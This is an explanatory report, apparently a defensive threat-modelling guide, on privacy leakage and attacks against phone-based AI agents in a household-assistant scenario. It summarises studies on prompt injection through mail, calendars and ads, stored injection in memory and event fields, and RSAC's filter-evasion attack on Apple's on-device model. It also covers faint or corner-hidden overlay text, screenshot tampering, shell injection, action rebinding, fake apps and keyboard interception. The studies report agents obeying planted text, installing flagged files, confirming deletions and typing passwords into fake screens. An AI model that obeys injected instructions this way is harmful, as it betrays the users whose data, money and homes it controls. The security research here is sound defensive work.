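Shen and colleagues take sensitivity into account. They plant private facts on a test phone, leave out those the task needs, and weight the rest with the three-point scale:

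leakage = total weight of the facts recovered / total weight of the facts planted

A model acting as the attacker examines every screenshot from the task and reports the facts it can recover. A leakage score of 1 means it recovered everything. With no protection, the score averaged 0.766 across the successful runs in a set of 28 tasks. Leakage is a better measure than excess exposure, but it only works when the tester knows every private fact on the phone.

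### Redaction and masking

Replacing names, numbers and other identifying text in the screenshot before it leaves the phone barely reduced leakage of private data in Shen and colleagues' tests, from 0.766 to 0.752. Faces, thumbnails and shopping recommendations remained visible.

Text redaction can also remove what the user is asking about. *PerceptFence* (2026) tested it on synthetic computer screens, for assistants that watch a shared screen. On types of screen not used during development, the redactor kept 76.3% of the harmless content. It deleted a server's address all 45 times because the address looked like an email address, though a support engineer might well have been asking about that server. Presidio, an existing redaction tool, removed file names and order numbers. A family asking about a missing grocery delivery would have the same problem if redaction removed the order number.

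Shen and colleagues' own system, CAPED, takes the task into account. A small language model, meant to run on the phone, first identifies the app the request concerns and its subject, such as a named person or a type of photo. For each screenshot, CAPED then works out which app is open and how private its screens usually are, and splits the image into text, icons and pictures. In messages, contacts and health apps, it covers both text and pictures by default and reveals what matches the request. In galleries, maps and file lists, it covers only the pictures. It uses a vision model to check whether a picture shows the requested subject. It also replaces names with consistent placeholders, so that the cloud model can follow references to a person without receiving the real name.

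| Protection | Tasks completed, of 28 | Leakage in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.766 |
| Text replacement only | 24 | 0.752 |
| CAPED without reading the request | 9 | 0.028 |
| CAPED without checking individual elements | 21 | 0.124 |
| Full CAPED | 25 | 0.268 |

The version that never reads the request leaks little mostly because it makes the phone unusable. Full CAPED looks much better on average, but in nine tasks with real apps (Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos), it reduced leakage only from 0.433 to 0.347. Private messages and medical photos appeared next to what the agent needed, and open-ended requests such as "find the latest receipt" required CAPED to reveal more. CAPED also treats screens it doesn't recognise as public, so a new health app might get no protection.

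Masking also makes the agent less able to complete tasks. On AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks, the agent completed 77 without CAPED and 64 with it, a fall from 66.4% to 55.2%. This happened more often because the altered screenshots led the agent down a different path, or because it used up its allotted steps, than because buttons were covered. Cen and colleagues report a smaller loss of about 8% in task performance with their own masking method, which reduced successful profiling by up to 58%. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) describes similar losses even when the agent could see the private data it needed, and attributes them largely to detectors that miss private content or cover too much.

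Some tasks don't require the model to see the private value. In Zhao and colleagues' system, the agent receives a placeholder labelled "home address", and trusted software fills in the real address at the last moment. The system also tracks where the value goes. This would suit the grocery order well, because the model doesn't need the street name, but it would not help with "What did my sister say about Sunday?", where the model has to read the message.

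Many apps still offer no functions for agents, and until they do, masking a pregnancy recommendation on the screen is better than uploading it. Zou and colleagues dismiss masking as a "band-aid" because screens remain difficult to audit, and it does leave that underlying problem in place. Even perfect masking does not limit what the provider does with the data that the task needs.

### Encrypted messages and operating-system agents

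Signal has decided to hide its whole app from AI assistants. On 20 November 2026, it announced that it would block screenshots by default on iPhones with iOS 27. On Android, it turns on a similar block when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen, because many manufacturers' versions of Android don't let it reliably detect attempted screenshots. Users can turn the protection off, according to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026).

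End-to-end encryption protects a message between two phones, but the recipient's phone has to decrypt it for display. If an assistant captures the text then, the message may end up on a server that neither Signal nor the sender controls. Signal made this argument in 2025, in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, when it blocked a Windows feature that takes regular screenshots. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, added in Bloomberg's *AI Agents ‘Perilous’ for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026) that encryption no longer matters if an attacker can hijack an agent's context. She now calls agents in the operating system "an existential threat to Signal", according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026). Signal's Udbhav Tiwari told Politico he fears that governments could demand what agents collect without having to break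 encryption or infect anyone's phone, according to Adevărul's *Telefonul mobil ar putea dezvălui totul despre tine*.

Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a documented way to keep agents out of an app's screen content, files, notifications and programming interfaces. All three declined to comment to Politico. Google states publicly that Gemini automates a task only when the user asks, works only in apps the user allows, and displays a notice while it runs. Apple has added a list of apps that Siri may not read, according to It's FOSS's *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri*, which cites the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Protected cloud processing could limit what the companies' staff see, but Signal objects that the companies still decide which guarantees to offer.

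These safeguards all depend on the person holding the phone. Her sister, who wrote the message, has no say and may never learn that an assistant read it. Adevărul reports that Ireland's data protection authority is examining this problem of third parties' data. Google's safeguards also don't let Signal refuse access on behalf of everyone in a conversation.

Signal's screenshot block has gaps too. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* points out that the block does not stop agents from reading notifications or files, or from reading the same conversation on another participant's phone if that person has turned protection off. When Reuters tested Muse with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, the agent read Signal messages through notifications on Android and through accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac. The new block prevents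 neither, because it does not cover notifications and Signal cannot reliably block screenshots on a Mac. It may still keep Gemini and Siri from capturing messages on the screen, which is its main purpose. For notifications, Signal's existing option to hide message text is more useful.

The opt-out for developers could conflict with what a user wants. A user with poor eyesight may want an assistant to read her messages aloud, just as she could legitimately show them to a friend. Signal lets her turn its protection off, but then the people who write to her lose protection too. The household's inventory should count a Signal conversation as exposed if an agent on any participant's phone can read it, although the family has no way to check the other phones.

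## Finding where hostile text enters the agent's input

The family's mailbox is in the data inventory because it holds private letters. It also belongs on a separate list of places where outsiders can write text that the assistant will later read. An attacker who has never touched the phone can use these places to try to influence what the assistant does.

### Marking the sources

Apple's presenters begin by listing every source that feeds the prompt and marking those outsiders can write to. Their tea-party app has six sources: the developer's instructions, the user's request, past tea orders, stored recipes, calendar events and a feed of friends' posts. The two they mark as untrusted are the calendar and the feed, where a supposed friend can post anything.

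The app lets people message recipes to each other, so if a user can save a recipe she receives, her collection can include text that someone else wrote. The risk depends on who wrote the text, wherever the app now stores it.

The table applies the procedure to the household assistant.

| Source | Who else can write to it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | nobody outside the manufacturer | trusted |
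| Spoken request | anyone within earshot | trusted only if the assistant knows who is speaking |
| Mail | anyone who has the address | untrusted |
| Calendar | anyone who can send an invitation | untrusted |
| Grocery app's screens | sellers, reviewers, advertisers | untrusted |
| Device list from the hub maker | anyone with a login who can rename a device | untrusted |
| Memory notes | nobody directly, but the assistant writes them after reading mail | untrusted |

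Reading the content is not a reliable way to find where hostile text enters. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who hide text by matching its colour to the background, or by using characters that a model reads but an app doesn't display. Attackers can also put instructions in images and sound recordings.

It also helps to mark individual fields. An invitation's title and description have plenty of room for an instruction, but its start time has hardly any. A function that returns only the start time therefore makes it harder for an attacker to pass instructions to the agent, although the time may still be false.

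### Changed parameters and changed actions

Data poisoning, which changes an action's parameters, and action poisoning, which changes the action itself, call for different checks.

Suppose the user asks what is on tomorrow, and text in a calendar event makes the assistant unlock the front door. Code that checks tool calls against the tools a task normally requires could block this, because reading a calendar doesn't require unlocking a door. But if the user says, "Tell my partner when the plumber is coming," and the message goes to a stranger, the same code would allow it, because the task requires sending a message. The code would also have to check the recipient.

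A forged confirmation from the plumbing company doesn't fit neatly into either category. The user has said to let the man in if he is the booked plumber, so she named both the action and the door. The forgery only makes her condition appear true. It doesn't need to contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions would find nothing.

### Text that waits

Apple's tea app can also set a brewing timer, and even this harmless-looking action can store hostile text, because the model writes the timer's optional label. If hostile text is already in the context, it can make the model copy further instructions into the label. When the user later asks for a list of her timers, the label brings those instructions into a new context, which is called stored injection. Apple's system allows for this by considering the current state of the system, as well as the type of action, when it decides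 whether to ask the user for confirmation.

The household assistant has a similar pair of tools, "create event" and "list events". A fraudster's email could make it add an event called "Boiler inspection", with instructions in the description. The assistant could then read those instructions a week later, when the user asks about her plans. She may have deleted the email by then, and the event looks like one the family added.

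After marking everything outsiders can write to directly, the modeller therefore also marks everything the agent can write to while untrusted text is in its context. This adds the memory notes and any events the assistant creates. The modeller repeats this second step until it adds nothing new.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of storage by how the text gets back into the context. Instructions in an email or an invitation have no effect until a request retrieves that item, while instructions in an assistant's long-term memory can enter every later conversation, whatever the user asks about. They list a 2024 demonstration in which a web page planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it keep sending out the user's data. In another, the planted instructions told ChatGPT to fetch new commands from a public website, so the attacker could change the attack without compromising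 ChatGPT again.

Hostile text can also take effect later in the same conversation. An email may contain an instruction for the assistant to act only when the user next says something ordinary, such as "thanks". By then the assistant has finished with the email, so a defence that monitors the assistant only while it reads untrusted content may miss the action.

### The lethal trifecta

The household assistant as a whole meets all three conditions in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025): it has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content, and it can communicate externally. Apple extends the third condition to any action with a side effect.

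The danger often comes from combining tools. "Search mail" reads private mail and text from strangers but sends nothing to other people, and "Send message" sends messages but reads nothing. An agent with both tools meets the whole condition, although neither tool does alone. The table shows some such pairs from the household assistant.

| Supplies private data and outside text | Supplies the side effect | Meets Willison's original condition | What an attacker could gain |
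|---|---|---|---|
| search mail | send message | yes | private letters, one-time codes |
| list events | send message | yes | the times when the house is empty |
| list events | create event, with the attacker as a guest | yes | the same times, sent in an invitation |
| read mail | unlock door | only with Apple's extension | a way into the home |
| list events | set window opening | only with Apple's extension | a way in, or a cold house |
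| read mail | set boiler temperature | only with Apple's extension | a home without heating |

The assistant has three tools that read mail or the calendar and seven that act: create event, send message, lock, unlock, set the windows, switch the boiler and set its temperature. Pairing each reading tool with each acting tool gives 21 pairs. All of them meet Apple's wider condition, and six also meet Willison's original one. The calendar and window pair has a precedent. In 2025, researchers used a calendar invitation to operate smart-home devices through Google's assistant.

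An attacker could exploit screen automation in the grocery app without needing any other tool. The screens show the family's address, sellers write the product descriptions, and the assistant can type a note to the driver or pay. Willison gives a similar example from the software platform GitHub, whose tool server could read strangers' public comments, open private code and publish the result.

He adds that when someone finds such an attack on a single product, the vendor usually fixes it by closing the route through which the data leaves. Nobody can do this when users combine tools from different companies.

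Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the test into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, as the plumber's visit does, the agent should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta suggests that an email agent could drop the first property by reading only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends. An assistant limited in this way could not read the plumbing company's confirmation.

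Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because his own test covered only data theft. He then pointed out a mistake in it on the forum Hacker News (simonw, 2025). Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe, but that pair can do harm even without private data. In a home, an attacker who can get the door unlocked doesn't need to read the family's data. For the lock, the windows and the boiler, the modeller should therefore ask only whether outside text can enter a context where the agent can use the tool. Even a product description in the grocery app is a threat to the front door if the agent reads it in such a context.

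The security blogger mbgsec (2025), in notes on the *Agents Rule of Two*, raises two further problems. The same inbox holds both private mail and spam, so a designer can't easily remove one and keep the other. It is also unclear whether "change state" includes an agent's own notes, though Apple's timer label is a good reason to include them.

### Ads, web pages and notifications

*Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how often phone agents act on hostile text from third parties. It covers eight research agents that operate apps through the screen. Each attack was run ten times on each agent, for a total of about 2,000 runs (the paper gives both 1,880 and "over 2,000"). The paper assumes that the user and the app developers are honest, and that the attacker can place text in an ad, a web page or a message but cannot tamper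 with Android or the agent.

To compare the routes hostile text can take into an agent's input, the researchers asked each agent to write a note and interrupted the task with text urging the agent to do something else. They recorded whether the text reached the agent's input, whether the agent planned to comply, and whether it completed the attack. Each row of the table covers 80 runs.

| Where the text appeared | Reached the agent | Agent planned to comply | Attack completed |
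|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen ad during the task | 78 | 75 | 75 (94%) |
| Banner ad | 79 | 54 | 52 (65%) |
| Web page shown inside an app | 77 | 54 | 50 (63%) |
| Full-screen ad when the app opens | 80 | 26 | 25 (31%) |
| Email notification | 68 | 14 | 10 (13%) |
| WhatsApp notification | 76 | 14 | 9 (11%) |

Du and colleagues suggest that an ad works best when it fills the screen in the middle of a task, and that an agent that has just started still follows the user's instruction. They also point out that the more reliable routes take the attacker more effort. To place such an ad, he has to get malicious advertising code into an app or control part of a web page, whereas to send an email he needs only the recipient's address. The researchers planted their ads in a modified notes app, so the study doesn't show whether a real advertising network would accept them.

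The low figures for email and WhatsApp understate the risk for the most capable of the eight agents, Mobile-Agent-E. It completed every harmless task in the study, but it also accounted for all nine successful attacks through WhatsApp and seven of the ten through email. When the researchers asked it to answer messages, which required reading them, hostile text got it to fetch a one-time code from another app and send it to the attacker in nine of ten runs. The three attacks that required moving between several apps succeeded against it in 25 of 30 runs and never succeeded against the other seven agents.

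Some of those seven failed for lack of skill. The agent M3A planned to comply in 22 of its 30 runs of these attacks but always got stuck before finishing. Another agent, MobA, could not answer an email even without an attack, so the failure of email attacks against it is weak evidence that it can resist them. If lack of skill is the usual reason for failure, agents will become easier to exploit as they become more capable, unless their resistance improves too.

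T3A is the best candidate for real resistance. It handled harmless email without trouble, received the hostile text in all 30 runs and never planned to comply. The researchers credit its design, in which the agent reads a text description of the screen and ignores images. That might explain resistance to a picture in an ad, but it is a weaker explanation for resistance to an email, which is text. The full-screen ad shown during the task still worked against T3A in nine of ten runs.

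Warnings from the phone's software did not reliably protect agents. In one attack, an ad led agents to a file from outside the official app store, and the browser warned that the file might be harmful. Mobile-Agent-E still downloaded and installed it in nine of ten runs, and AppAgent did so in six.

The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and are now old, so these percentages should not go into a threat model of a current phone. When the researchers swapped models inside M3A, an ad misled three of the four in seven or eight of ten runs each. It never misled the fourth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, but that model also ignored harmless on-screen advice and was probably not processing the text at all. The comparison between routes is more useful, because it gives a modeller good reason to list ads and embedded web pages alongside mail.

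### RSAC's test of Apple's model

Newer phones also include a small language model that any app can call. RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, attacked Apple's version and described the method in *Rotten Apples*. In the scenario, an iPhone app uses the model to process emails or web pages, some of which an attacker has written.

The attacker must make the model follow the attacker's text instead of the app's instructions, and must get the result past filters that appear to check everything going into and out of the model. For the first, the researchers used Neural Exec, in which an optimisation program searches for strings that look like gibberish to a person but make a model carry out whatever instruction is placed between them. For the second, they had the model write the forbidden text backwards after a Unicode character that makes a screen display it the right way round,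 so the filters received only the reversed text.

The attack succeeded on 76 of 100 prompts assembled at random from three collections: typical app instructions, offensive sentences for the model to produce, and Wikipedia paragraphs that served as harmless surrounding text.

RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025. Apple strengthened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026, but has not publicly described every change, according to Fox News. RSAC does not report a new success rate after the update, so the 76% rate applies to the earlier versions. It is unknown how well the current versions resist a modified attack.

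In RSAC's shorter account, *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, the researchers say they saw no sign that criminals had used the method. They estimate that 100,000 to more than a million people were using vulnerable apps. This figure is very rough because they worked it out from the number of App Store reviews, assuming that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one.

### From a hijacked model to a harmed user

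RSAC counted an attempt as successful when the model produced text its filters should have blocked. An insult on the screen does not by itself cause a loss of money or data. RSAC says the damage depends on the data and functions the developer has given the model, and on any other defences in the app. *Security reserchers tricked Apple Intelligence into cursing*, a short summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, reports that the researchers confirmed the method could also create or change contacts. RSAC's own two accounts do not describe a test of this.

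RSAC's task was in one respect harder than a burglar's, because "Unlock the front door" contains nothing that a filter for harmful language would block. Brodt and colleagues treat prompt injection as the first stage of an attack and jailbreaking, which means overcoming the model's refusals, as the second. They note that an attacker may not need the second stage if he wants something the model would do for its user anyway. The household assistant, for example, routinely unlocks the door for its user.

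Several other things still have to go right for the burglar. The assistant must retrieve his email during a task in which the unlock tool is available. The model must follow the text and return a valid call with the right parameters. The code around the model must then run the call, the hub maker's cloud must accept it, and the burglar must reach the door before someone locks it again. In Du and colleagues' email runs, 68 of 80 attempts reached the agent, but only 14 changed its plan and 10 achieved the attacker's goal.

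But an attacker can send more than one email. If each had a 12.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74%. Real attempts aren't independent, because when one message fails, a similar one often will too, although the attacker can reword it. Willison similarly argues that catching 95% of attacks, as some products claim to do, is a failing grade in web security.

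The first version of the household assistant makes the later steps easy, because no code on the phone checks the model's decision to unlock the door.

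## Finding what other apps on the phone can do to the agent

A fraudster who emails the family depends on the assistant reading his message, but an app on the phone can affect the assistant more directly. Suppose the child installs a free puzzle game whose developer wants to interfere with agents. Without breaking into Android, the game may be able to draw on the screen the assistant reads, open another app just before the assistant taps, or receive the text the assistant types.

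### The malicious app as an adversary

The adversary is an installed app with the permissions every app gets, plus any the user has granted. It can't alter Android, the assistant or the cloud model. Android also stops it from reading other apps' data or pressing their buttons. The agent can do both, so the app's developer tries to get the agent to do them instead. Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, because an outsider directs how it uses its legitimate authority.

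| Permission | What it allows | Typical honest use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | show its own screens, open other apps, receive messages that software broadcasts to any listener | almost every app |
| Drawing over other apps | put windows and text on top of other apps | floating chat icons, screen dimmers |
| Access to shared files | read and change files in common storage | file managers |
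| Accessibility service | read the screen and typed text, press buttons | screen readers |

The modeller should record which permission each attack needs, because this shows how much danger the agent adds. An app with accessibility access can already read the family's messages and place a grocery order. An app with no special permissions can do neither on its own, but may be able to do so through an agent. Android checks the caller of an app function, so most of the weaknesses below affect agents that work through the screen instead.

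### Text that only the agent sees

A person and an agent can see different things on the same screen. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested this in *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) on five open-source frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. All five run on a PC and control the phone through the Android Debug Bridge. The researchers designed seven attacks and ran each 20 times per agent. Every framework was vulnerable to at least six.

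In one attack, an app with permission to draw over other apps covered the screen with a transparent layer of very faint text. People generally can't see text below about 5% opacity. Even at 2%, each of six vision models read the text in at least 18 of 20 trials, and GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it every time. The text was a neutral phrase, so these figures measure only whether a model can read hidden text, not whether it obeys it. In Du and colleagues' email tests, hostile text usually reached the agents but seldom changed their plans.

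Rounded corners can hide text completely. An app draws a full rectangle, but the edge of the display cuts off its corners. If the corner's radius is R pixels, the hidden strip at a distance of y pixels from the top has this width:

w = R − √(R² − (R − y)²)

On Google's Pixel 4, R is 132. At 12 pixels from the top, the strip is a little under 80 pixels wide, enough for a short command in small letters. All five agents read text placed there. The area behind a front camera can hide text in a similar way.

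*When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng et al., 2026) measures what agents do when they find such content. The attacker publishes the app the agent operates, so he needs no special permission. He adds a decoy button behind the camera and a faint message, such as a claim that file sharing is locked until the user verifies her account. For agents that read a text description of the screen, he uses tiny controls and misleading labels. He keeps the same wording whatever the user later asks for.

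The team tested five research frameworks on 546 tasks in 13 modified apps. On average, agents pressed the decoy within five steps in 67.2% of tasks. AppAgent, the only framework that relies on screenshots alone, did so in 56% to 84% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of task. False claims about the app's condition worked best. Used alone, with standard wording, they misled agents in 42.3% of cases, compared with 21.4% for supposed shortcuts and 11.7% for recommendations.

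In a user study, 186 participants viewed screenshots containing the faint text and nine others used an app on their own phones. None of the 195 mentioned the text. Even after learning where to look, 37.1% of the screenshot group couldn't see it. Asking a user to watch the agent work is therefore no defence against this attack.

The decoy did no harm in these tests, and a dishonest grocery app could overcharge the family without an agent's help. But the agent has access to things the app doesn't, so the app could use similar hidden text to try to get the agent to share the family's mail or unlock a door.

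Li and colleagues ran the AutoDroid framework with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite at four levels of reasoning. On tasks that the apps supported, the agent pressed the decoy 43.3% of the time at the lowest level and 79.1% at the highest. They suggest that longer reasoning may lead the model to repeatedly reuse the planted claim as evidence. Although they tested this with only one model in one framework, the result is a good reason not to count longer reasoning as a control without testing it.

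The two teams propose opposite treatments for faint text. Zhang and colleagues would increase the contrast of each screenshot, which may expose the text or wash it out. Li and colleagues would shrink or blur the image, because they saw small models miss the text and suspect image compression was the reason. Blurring may also make the agent perform worse. Both treatments are still proposals, and a modeller should treat them as probabilistic controls.

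### Changing the picture on its way to the model

An attacker can also alter the agent's screenshot without changing what the phone displays. Four of the five frameworks that Zhang and colleagues examined save each screenshot in shared storage, and the PC collects it 50 to 500 milliseconds later, or about 210 on average. A malicious app with file access can check for a new screenshot every 5 to 10 milliseconds, so it has time to add text before the PC collects the file. The attack succeeded in 19 or 20 of 20 trials against each of the four. The fifth framework, MobA, sends the screenshot straight to the PC, so there is no file to alter.

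The team also hid content in a picture's colour information while keeping its brightness the same, a change that people hardly notice. Someone who reviews the saved screenshots after an incident may therefore find nothing unusual. In principle, an attacker could send such a picture through a messaging app and would not need a malicious app. According to The Hacker News, the researchers call this an extension of their work and have not measured it.

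Agents that read a text description of the screen have a similar weakness. *From Assistants to Adversaries* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 11 attack surfaces on five research frameworks and four unnamed commercial agents. An overlay that added false elements to the description disrupted three of the commercial agents in all ten trials. These agents follow scripts that look for particular elements, so they could not continue when the elements changed. For the family, this would probably mean a missed delivery.

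### From the screen to the controlling PC

If a framework runs on a PC, an altered picture can also cause the PC to run an attacker's commands. To type text, four of the five frameworks insert the model's text into a command and pass that command to the PC's shell, the program that interprets commands. The shell treats certain punctuation marks as the start of a new command. If hidden text in the picture causes the model to type a string containing such a mark, the PC runs whatever follows it.

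In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this worked in all 20 trials against each of the four. It failed against Open-AutoGLM, which encodes the text before sending it, so the text reaches the shell without special punctuation.

The researchers also demonstrated a complete attack on AppAgent. The user had asked the agent only to message a friend. A faint overlay showed a false notice that the network was synchronising and asked the agent to wait three seconds. The agent waited, which gave the malicious app more time to alter the next screenshot. The altered screenshot contained instructions on what to type, and the PC then ran the researchers' harmless command. The paper's introduction says that this attack needs only file access, but the demonstration also used the permission to draw over other apps. File access alone may still be enough, since altering screenshots nearly always worked without the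 extra delay.

The household assistant doesn't use a PC, but anyone who runs one of these frameworks at home should treat the PC, and any work files and passwords on it, as part of the system under attack.

### Changing the screen before the tap

If the screen changes while an agent waits for the model's decision, its tap lands on something else. Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this delay into an attack they call action rebinding:

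1. The user asks the agent to do something in the attacker's app, such as writing a note.
2. The app displays a harmless button in the same position as a sensitive button in another app.
3. The agent captures the screen and decides to press the harmless button.
4. While the model is deciding, the attacker's app opens the other app.
5. The agent taps the planned position and presses the sensitive button.

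The malicious app needs none of the permissions Android classes as dangerous, because Android lets apps open one another. It also contains no code that does anything forbidden, and none of the 67 scanners on the malware-checking site VirusTotal flagged it. Filters for hostile instructions don't help either, because the agent's decision is correct for the screen it saw.

The team attacked six open-source agents to make them carry out 15 tasks, including sending a text message, installing an app, buying something and deleting files. Mobile-Agent-v3 and Droidrun carried out all 15, and the others carried out at least ten each. The team also timed five of the agents and found that the average delay between observing and acting ranged from 4.18 seconds for AutoGLM to 15.43 seconds for Mobile-Agent-v3, which leaves plenty of time to switch apps.

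The agent captures the screen before it starts reasoning, so longer reasoning gives an attacker more time to act. Qian and colleagues point out that a forced pause for reasoning, which some developers add for safety, has this effect. A second model that reviews each decision would too if it worked from the old screenshot.

Agents also helped the attacker by recovering from their mistakes. An agent that ended up in the wrong app would often return to the attacker's app and try again, which let the attacker take another step. Three of five agents recovered every time, and the other two did so in 45.7% of cases. Restricting an agent to certain apps made it return more directly, which made the attack more reliable. That restriction evidently didn't stop taps from reaching other apps, though one enforced by the operating system could.

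When a confirmation dialog for deleting files appeared without explanation, the agents refused in 59 of 60 trials. When the malicious app first announced that storage was full and the phone needed cleaning, the agents confirmed the deletion in 34 of 60 trials, ranging from 3 of 10 trials for the most resistant agents to 10 of 10 for AutoGLM. The paper's introduction describes an increase from 0% to 100%, which matches only AutoGLM's results.

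The attack has demanding preconditions. The user must give the agent a task in the malicious app, the attacker must know where the buttons appear on that model of phone, and for longer attacks the other app must reopen where it was left. A user watching the screen would see the apps switch, so Qian and colleagues suggest that the malicious app could wait until motion sensors indicate that nobody is holding the phone.

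Screens also change without any attacker. In one of the paper's examples, a call comes in while the agent is preparing to send a message, and the agent's tap answers the call instead. The household assistant could order the wrong item if the grocery app reloads its product list while the model is selecting its next action.

Checking the screen again just before acting helps a great deal. In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested a simpler timing attack, in which a pop-up appeared a few milliseconds before the tap. It worked against seven of the nine agents according to the paper's results, though its introduction reports all nine. They then modified Mobile-Agent-v2 to check the screen before each action and match the action to a particular screen element. The pop-up had succeeded in all ten trials before the change and failed in all ten afterward. An invisible overlay that intercepted taps also failed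 in every trial after the change.

This check still leaves a short gap before the tap. To close it, the operating system would have to accept a tap only if the intended app and button were still there.

### Fake apps and fake screens

An agent can also carry out the right action in the wrong app, as Doubao did when it opened the counterfeits of WeChat and Gmail that Zou and colleagues had installed. The kind of counterfeit that works depends on how the agent opens apps. In Wu and colleagues' tests, three research frameworks that tap icons on the home screen chose apps with copied icons and names in all 30 trials. The four commercial agents ask Android to open an app by its package name, the identifier in its code, so copied icons did not fool them, but all four opened counterfeits with forged package names.

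The forged names are less alarming than they sound, because the researchers first replaced the real apps with the counterfeits. An attacker would need a phone that didn't already have the real app, or an owner who had installed the counterfeit instead.

Deep links, addresses that open a particular page inside an app, are the more practical problem. A malicious app can register for the same address as a real app, and this attack worked against all four commercial agents. A link to a map app contained the start and destination of the journey, so the malicious app could learn where the user lived and worked.

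The attacker may also imitate a single screen. Zhang and colleagues used an app with accessibility access to detect when WeChat opened and cover it with a copy of the login page. All five frameworks entered the user's password in all 20 trials. The attack works only if the user has told the agent her password, which is a good reason never to share it with the agent.

The fake notice that Zou and colleagues showed on Doubao's virtual display is closer to the household assistant's situation. Their malicious app, which could draw over other apps and use accessibility services, waited until Doubao opened Gmail, then displayed a notice that the network was slow, with a refresh button. Doubao pressed the button. The researchers explain that the malicious app could connect this tap to a hidden action, such as confirming a subscription. A user who opened Gmail herself would not see the notice.

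Zou and colleagues provide evidence that the attack is possible, but they do not say how often it worked in repeated trials, so readers can conclude little about how likely it is to succeed. Doubao also refused to transfer money or delete email in their tests, which limits what an attacker could gain.

### Open control channels

Outside agents have no standard way to type into Android apps, so some frameworks use a method that developers made for testing. Open-AutoGLM broadcasts everything it types, and any app that listens for the broadcast receives the text. That app needs no permission, and nothing appears on the screen.

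Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA use the broadcast only when the text contains characters outside the basic English set. The Hacker News examined the code and found that Mobile-Agent-v3 broadcasts only those characters, whereas MobA broadcasts the whole message if it contains even one, such as an accented letter in someone's name. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack using a recipient's name with such characters and intercepted the text in all 20 trials against each of the three frameworks. AppAgent and AppAgentX type by another method, so this attack fails against them.

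An app with accessibility access could read what all five frameworks typed, including passwords. It could also read whatever a person types, so the agent does not cause this weakness.

Three of the four commercial agents that Wu and colleagues studied also wrote sensitive information to Android's system log. The researchers recovered several rounds of a user's instructions from one agent's log entries. The risk is greatest on a phone with debugging switched on or with Android's protections removed.

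### What applies to a preinstalled assistant

Most of these results come from research frameworks, and some of the studies are more informative than others about assistants that manufacturers build into phones.

| Study | Agents tested | Permission the malicious app needs | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | five research frameworks controlled from a PC | none to intercept broadcasts; otherwise drawing over apps, file access or accessibility | no reply by mid-July 2026 |
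| Qian and colleagues | six open-source agents | nothing that Android classes as dangerous for a single tap; notifications for some longer attacks | none mentioned with the results |
| Li and colleagues | five research frameworks | none, because the attacker publishes the app | none mentioned with the results |
| Zou and colleagues | Doubao, a system-integrated assistant | drawing over apps and accessibility for the fake notice | none mentioned with the tests |
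| Wu and colleagues | five research frameworks and four commercial agents | drawing over apps for most screen attacks; none for fake apps and links | two device makers acknowledged the reports |

The household assistant doesn't need a debugging connection, so it should not have the exposed screenshot file, the broadcast keyboard or the route to a PC. The modeller should still ask the manufacturer how the assistant stores screenshots and enters text.

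Action rebinding would be difficult for the puzzle game because the family has approved screen automation only for the grocery app, so the game would have to get into the grocery app's session. The grocery app's own developer does not have this difficulty, nor does an app that can draw on the virtual display.

The commercial agents in Wu and colleagues' study resisted some attacks that worked on every research framework. For example, instructions displayed on the screen misled only one of the four commercial agents, and only in its image-based mode. The researchers suggest that these products left less to the language model and followed fixed rules more often. The household assistant may not have this advantage, since its model does all the planning.

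These weaknesses are also harder to report than they should be. Zhang and colleagues contacted Tencent and Alibaba, but those companies' security teams do not clearly cover open-source research projects. The researchers then emailed the frameworks' maintainers. The Hacker News found the main flaws still in the current code on 17 July 2026 and could not find a published security policy for any of the five projects. The researchers told the outlet that they had no evidence of criminals using the attacks. Microsoft had a similar flaw in its agent framework Semantic Kernel, where a model's output could reach a shell. It published two vulnerability notices and released a fix.

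### Checking an agent for these weaknesses

Open-AutoGLM's confirmation prompt is an unreliable defence against most of these attacks because the model decides which actions are sensitive based on the screen the attacker has altered. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the decision depend on the action itself. Even then, a prompt would not stop an app that only listens.

The table applies to any phone agent. Where no design change removes a weakness, the table gives the best available way to limit the damage.

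| Weakness | Precondition | Visible sign | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text from another app | permission to draw over apps | none on the screen; the app appears in Android's list of apps with this permission | capture only the intended app's window |
| Hidden text in the app itself | a dishonest developer or a modified copy of the app | none for most people | no complete fix; keep mail and door tools out of that task |
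| Text under corners or the camera | permission to draw over apps, or control of the app | visible only in a saved screenshot | mask those areas before the model sees the image (a workaround) |
| Altered screenshot | file access and a screenshot in shared storage | none on the screen | send the image directly, without a file |
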